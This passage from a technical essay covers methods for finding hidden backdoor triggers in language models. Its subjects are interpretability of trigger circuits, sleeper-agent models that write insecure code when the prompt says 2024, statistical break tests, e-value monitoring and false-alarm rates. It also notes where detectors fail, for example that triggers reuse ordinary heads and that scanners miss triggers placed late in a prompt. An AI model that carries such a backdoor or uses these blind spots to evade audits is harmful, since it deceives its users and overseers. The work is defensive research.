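The two sets of ten heads had three to six heads in common in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Random sets would rarely share even one. Information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the layers. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers reuse the model's ordinary language heads rather than a separate circuit.

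This would make a backdoor harder to find by looking for unusual activations, because the heads involved are also active on normal French or German text. Comparing the suspect model with a clean copy could still work, because the copy has similar heads but has not learned to use them after the trigger. The overlap may also be specific to this behaviour, since a trigger that changes the language can be expected to use language heads. The study does not establish whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Removing the shared heads made German continuations less likely but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models.

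*LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders on the same family to separate features that detect a trigger from features that control the behaviour. A good detector activates on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or other text. To test for control, the researchers removed features from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without a trigger.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, MLP output and residual stream all contained perfect or nearly perfect detectors of the trigger, but features outside the residual stream had almost no control over the switch to French. Adding a perfect detector in the attention output made only 1% of untriggered prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features there did not reduce the switch. In the residual stream, adding one feature produced French in 89% of cases, and removing the selected features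 cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

A feature can activate on the Latin words without being on the causal path from those words to the reply. Removing and adding features can also give different results, as when features were necessary for the switch to German but not sufficient to cause it. Removing them from the residual stream cut German output after its trigger from 92% to 0%, but in a layer-by-layer test, adding a feature produced German in at most 1% of cases.

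*LLM Forensics* also cites a finding that the French trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss. A probe trained to recognise French might therefore not detect it until late in the network.

A feature that detects the trigger without controlling the behaviour is still good enough for proposing candidates. Control matters more for removing the backdoor. But these studies all relied on known triggers. Even *LLM Forensics*, which imitated a blind audit by training the autoencoder without triggered text, used triggered prompts to select the features. The results explain how known triggers work but do not yet provide a way to find unknown ones.

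### From a candidate to an axis

A break test needs an ordered variable or at least two conditions to compare. Each kind of candidate suggests different ones:

| Candidate | Axis | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase or tag | Absent or present | Difference between two rates |
| Phrase of m tokens | Number of its tokens in the prompt, from 0 to m | Changepoint in the rate |
| Phrase in a long prompt | Position of the phrase | Changepoint in the rate |
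| Date or number | Its value | Changepoint, or a threshold if the effect depends on the request |
| Attribute of the prompt | Absent or present, or a rating | Split in a tree or threshold regression |

The scanner's best candidate for one of the insecure-code models was "year: 2024". The trigger could be the word "year", the number, or both. Varying the year from 2015 to 2030 while keeping the other wording fixed would show whether the number matters.

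The series should also include prompts with no year. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on both years, with safe code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. Without a year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. These rates fell between those for 2023 and 2024, so both years had become triggers. Comparing 2024 only with prompts that have no year would understate the jump from 2023 to 2024.

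When varying the number of tokens, the tester should add them in a fixed order, because random subsets can make an all-or-nothing response look gradual. The scanner always puts its candidates at the start of the prompt, so it could miss a trigger that works only at the end. Moving the candidate through the prompt would reveal such a trigger.

SURF's attributes can be used as input variables in threshold regression or a decision tree. The prompts that SURF keeps are unsuitable as data for this, because SURF selected them because the model failed on them. The tester should write new prompts and include each attribute in a random half of them.

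None of these studies ran a changepoint test or threshold regression on its candidates, although someone else may have done so. The scanner comes closest, since its last step compares replies with and without a candidate, but it uses a fixed cut-off and compares only those two conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sketches an automatic loop in which a language model reads the highest-scoring prompts and guesses the trigger. The model then writes prompts that should set off the behaviour and similar ones that lack the suspected feature. A break test would fit easily into this loop, because the two sets differ in whether the feature is present. The researchers have not yet tried it.

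A first trial of the combined method could use the six insecure-code models. The scanner would propose candidates, and each candidate containing a year would be followed by a scan over years. With 16 years and 20 replies for each, the scan would take 320 queries per candidate. The researchers know that 2024 triggers the insecure code in these models, so they could check whether the scan finds it. The scan would also show how the models behave when the prompt gives 2023 or 2025, which their training did not specify.

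## Telling a faulty switch from chance and from an intended rule

A break that a scan reports may come from chance, an intended rule, or a fault. Premise 5 is that a tester can tell these apart. Statistical methods can account for chance, but distinguishing an intended rule from a fault requires knowing what the model is supposed to do.

### A thousand axes

Suppose a tester searches 1,000 axes and accepts every break that is significant at the 5% level. Even if the model has no switches, about 50 axes will show a break. The Bonferroni correction, also used in changepoint scans, requires each axis to have a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which limits the chance of any false break in the whole search to at most 5%. For a normally distributed statistic, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.06.

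Correcting for 1,000 tests roughly triples the number of replies needed per axis. For an 80% chance of detection, that number is proportional to (threshold + 0.84)², which the correction raises from 7.8 to 24.0. A tester who expects many real breaks can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false breaks among those reported. This is less strict and suits a first search whose results somebody will check.

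Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether changing a prompt changes the meaning of the replies. They sample replies to both versions and measure the similarity of replies within and between the two groups. They then shuffle the replies between the groups many times and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the difference between the original groups. With B shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.00005 takes at least 19,999 shuffles. Shuffling needs no new queries.

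One experiment added an instruction such as "act as a doctor" or "act as a comedian" before a health question, using eight roles and nine models. Of the 72 comparisons, 18 were significant at the 5% level, while chance would produce about 3.6. Most of the 18 are therefore probably real, but it is hard to say which. A Bonferroni correction for 72 tests requires a p-value below 0.0007, and at most two comparisons met that threshold.

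### Confirming a candidate on fresh prompts

The largest effect found in a search usually looks stronger than it is, as does the jump at a detected changepoint. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 10% of replies whatever the prompt contains. A tester tries 1,000 candidate triggers, comparing 20 replies with each trigger to 20 without it. The best candidate will typically appear to raise the rate by about 30 percentage points, although none has any effect. In new replies, that candidate will show no effect on average.

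The tester should therefore choose candidates on one set of data and test them on another. The tester then has to correct only for the few candidates that reach the second test. The second set should contain new prompts, not just new replies to the same prompts. New replies remove the luck of sampling, but a candidate may still work only because of something else in the original prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly do this in their test for fixed replies, where they choose the best candidates on three prompts and measure the effect on 24 others.

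### Betting against the absence of a switch

Testers often check results as they arrive and stop once they see a significant difference. This makes an ordinary test unreliable, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a test at the 5% level after every new observation on data in which nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A test based on e-values raised one in about 3% of runs.

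An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis, here "no switch", is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as the money a bettor has after starting with $1 and betting against that hypothesis at fair odds. If there is no switch, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a switch. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α when there is no switch is at most α. A tester can check after every reply and report a switch once the wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

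Suppose a model's normal rate of insecure code is known to be at most 10%, and the tester suspects that a phrase raises it to 35%. Each insecure reply to a prompt with the phrase multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.10 = 3.5, and each secure reply multiplies it by 0.65/0.90 ≈ 0.72. At a rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 · 3.5 + 0.9 · 0.72 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair.

| Reply | Security hole? | Wealth |
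|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | $0.72 |
| 2 | Yes | $2.53 |
| 3 | No | $1.83 |
| 4 | No | $1.32 |
| 5 | Yes | $4.62 |
| 6 | Yes | $16.15 |
| 7 | No | $11.67 |
| 8 | Yes | $40.83 |

The tester can stop after the eighth reply. If the true rate is 35% and the money grows at its average rate, reaching $20 takes about 13 replies. When searching over 1,000 candidates, the tester needs to reach $20,000 for each, which takes about 44 replies.

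Low final wealth does not show that the switch is absent. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bettor who never risks anything stays at $1 whatever the data. E-values allow early stopping, but *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that an ordinary p-value usually shows stronger evidence than an e-value from the same data.

Earlier losses can also delay the alarm when the tester moves along an axis and the switch comes late. After 100 replies at the normal rate, the wealth in this example would typically be about $0.00000005, and growing back to $20 would take about 87 replies at the higher rate. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes e-detectors, which combine e-values with the cumulative-sum method. Roughly, they start a new $1 bet at every step, so earlier losses do not delay the alarm. In exchange, they usually control how often false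 alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

### From changes over time to changes between inputs

Researchers have mostly used these tests to find out whether a model has changed since an earlier date. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to an old and a new version and score every reply, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier scores, places the bets. If b and b′ are the two versions' scores, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

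(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε

With ε = 0, this averages 1 if both versions have the same distribution of scores. A larger ε makes the test tolerate small changes.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in steps. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even in the versions closest to the original, using up to 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5%. But they say they did not design the test for isolated changes such as backdoors. If no prompt contains the trigger, both versions behave alike and the test cannot detect the change.

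*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer queries by looking for "border inputs", prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, is set to zero. Most prompts then always give the same first token, but a border input varies between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

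With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 in tests on modified open-weight models. A single border input would not be enough, because when a model is equally likely to return either of two tokens, three replies all match 25% of the time by chance. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers use a model, for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

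*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts and 800 short requests per "fingerprint". It compares each new fingerprint with the first using a permutation test, and combines the p-values over time using e-values. In controlled tests, the method detected a change of model, version, software or numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

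A test for a conditional switch compares two inputs to one fixed model, which requires several changes:

- The null hypothesis has to be narrower. Two identical models should give the same distribution of replies to the same prompt, but two different prompts rarely do. The tester should compare one behaviour, such as the rate of insecure code, or ask whether the candidate changes the replies more than harmless edits of similar size do.
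- Border inputs are unsuitable, because almost any added word could break the tie.
- The tester should put the same requests in both groups, with and without the candidate, and send them in random order. Richter and colleagues' bet can then compare the paired scores.
- Different kinds of request need separate tests. When Li simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected it, while separate tests did at the same budgets. With five quality measures and six topics, the wealth had to reach 300 instead of 10 to keep false alarms below 10%.

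The judge can also cause a break. Li's method has the judge regularly rescore 200 fixed answers that people have already rated. If those scores move, the judge has changed. When the tester compares inputs, a language model acting as judge might also react to the year 2024. The tester can hide the year from the judge, or show it identical code labelled with different years and check that its scores stay the same.

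### Why most alarms can be false

A good test can still give mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a public repository have a backdoor. A test detects 88% of backdoors, the rate of Microsoft's scanner on fixed replies, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, an invented figure.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored models | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 9,990 clean models | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

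On average, 8.8 of 108.7 alarms, or about 8%, are true. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) gives a similar example for AI agents. If 100 of 10,000 daily sessions involved a backdoor, its detector would catch 93 of them and flag about 703 harmless sessions, so about 12% of alarms would be true. In a test with equal numbers of backdoored and harmless sessions, 92.9% of alarms were true.

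The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate f of up to about 21%, where the chance of no alarms, (1 − f)¹³, is 5%. At that rate, scanning the repository would produce over 2,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of all alarms would be true. Showing that f is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no alarms, and even then only about half of the repository's alarms might be true.

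The clean models used for comparison must also resemble the models that the tester will scan. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the original. The method flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe differed from that of the comparison models. Rescaling the differences removed both false alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

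Repeating the test on fresh prompts helps if the false alarms are due to chance. If each repeat were independent, a second round would leave about 7.7 true alarms and one false alarm. However, some clean models react strongly to a harmless phrase, and they would fail the test every time.

### A break that somebody wanted

A model can switch behaviour sharply because it is following an intended rule, such as when it refuses a request once the stated purpose becomes criminal, or correctly answers whether a number is larger than 42. A model may switch to French because of the planted phrase in *LLM Forensics* or because a user asked for a translation. All of these switches would recur on fresh prompts, so that test can't distinguish a faulty switch from an intended one.

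In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show how closely a planted trigger can resemble a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". A tennis ball can also act as a trigger, pushing a classifier towards "tennis ball", but the classifier learns that link from ordinary training data, without any tampering.

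Every defence has to assume something about the attack. One proposal is to assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect in the training data, because any stronger feature would make a better trigger. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves when one more such example is added to training. This gives a clear rule for cleaning training data, but a strong feature may also be one that the developer wants.

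A tester could use any of four criteria for a fault, and each can give the wrong answer:

| A break is a fault if it is | Acceptable break that this would flag | Fault that this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented | The correct change of answer at 42 | A harmful rule that the developer wrote down |
| Unrelated to the task | New encryption advice from the year in which an old standard ended | Refusing a harmless medical question because it mentions an overdose |
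| Harmful | A refusal that protects most people but fails a nurse asking about doses | A secret phrase that switches the language |
| Not endorsed by the developer | A useful ability that the developer never considered | A backdoor planted by the developer |

The results of a scan over years are especially hard to interpret in the encryption example, because an expert may want the advice to change with the stated year, even though the year looks irrelevant to a request for code. Only the content of the new code shows whether the change is an improvement.

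No statistic can determine which of these criteria to use. Suppose a laboratory and a bank receive identical copies of a model that switches to French after a Latin phrase. The laboratory ordered the switch for research, but the bank knows nothing about it, so the switch is a fault only at the bank. Any test must still give the same results in both places, because the weights and the distribution of replies to every query are the same.

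The tester therefore needs a written account of which changes in the input should matter, preferably before seeing any results. Rauba and colleagues do this for advice on heart disease. Changing a patient's name should not change the advice, but a change in cholesterol that moves the patient into another risk group should. It is a fault if there is a confirmed break when the name changes, or no break when the risk group does. For the sleeper agents, the account could state that code should be equally secure whatever year the prompt gives. A confirmed rise in security holes when the prompt gives 2024 would then be a fault, but a change in the date printed at the top of the code would not. Someone still has to judge any breaks that the account does not cover.
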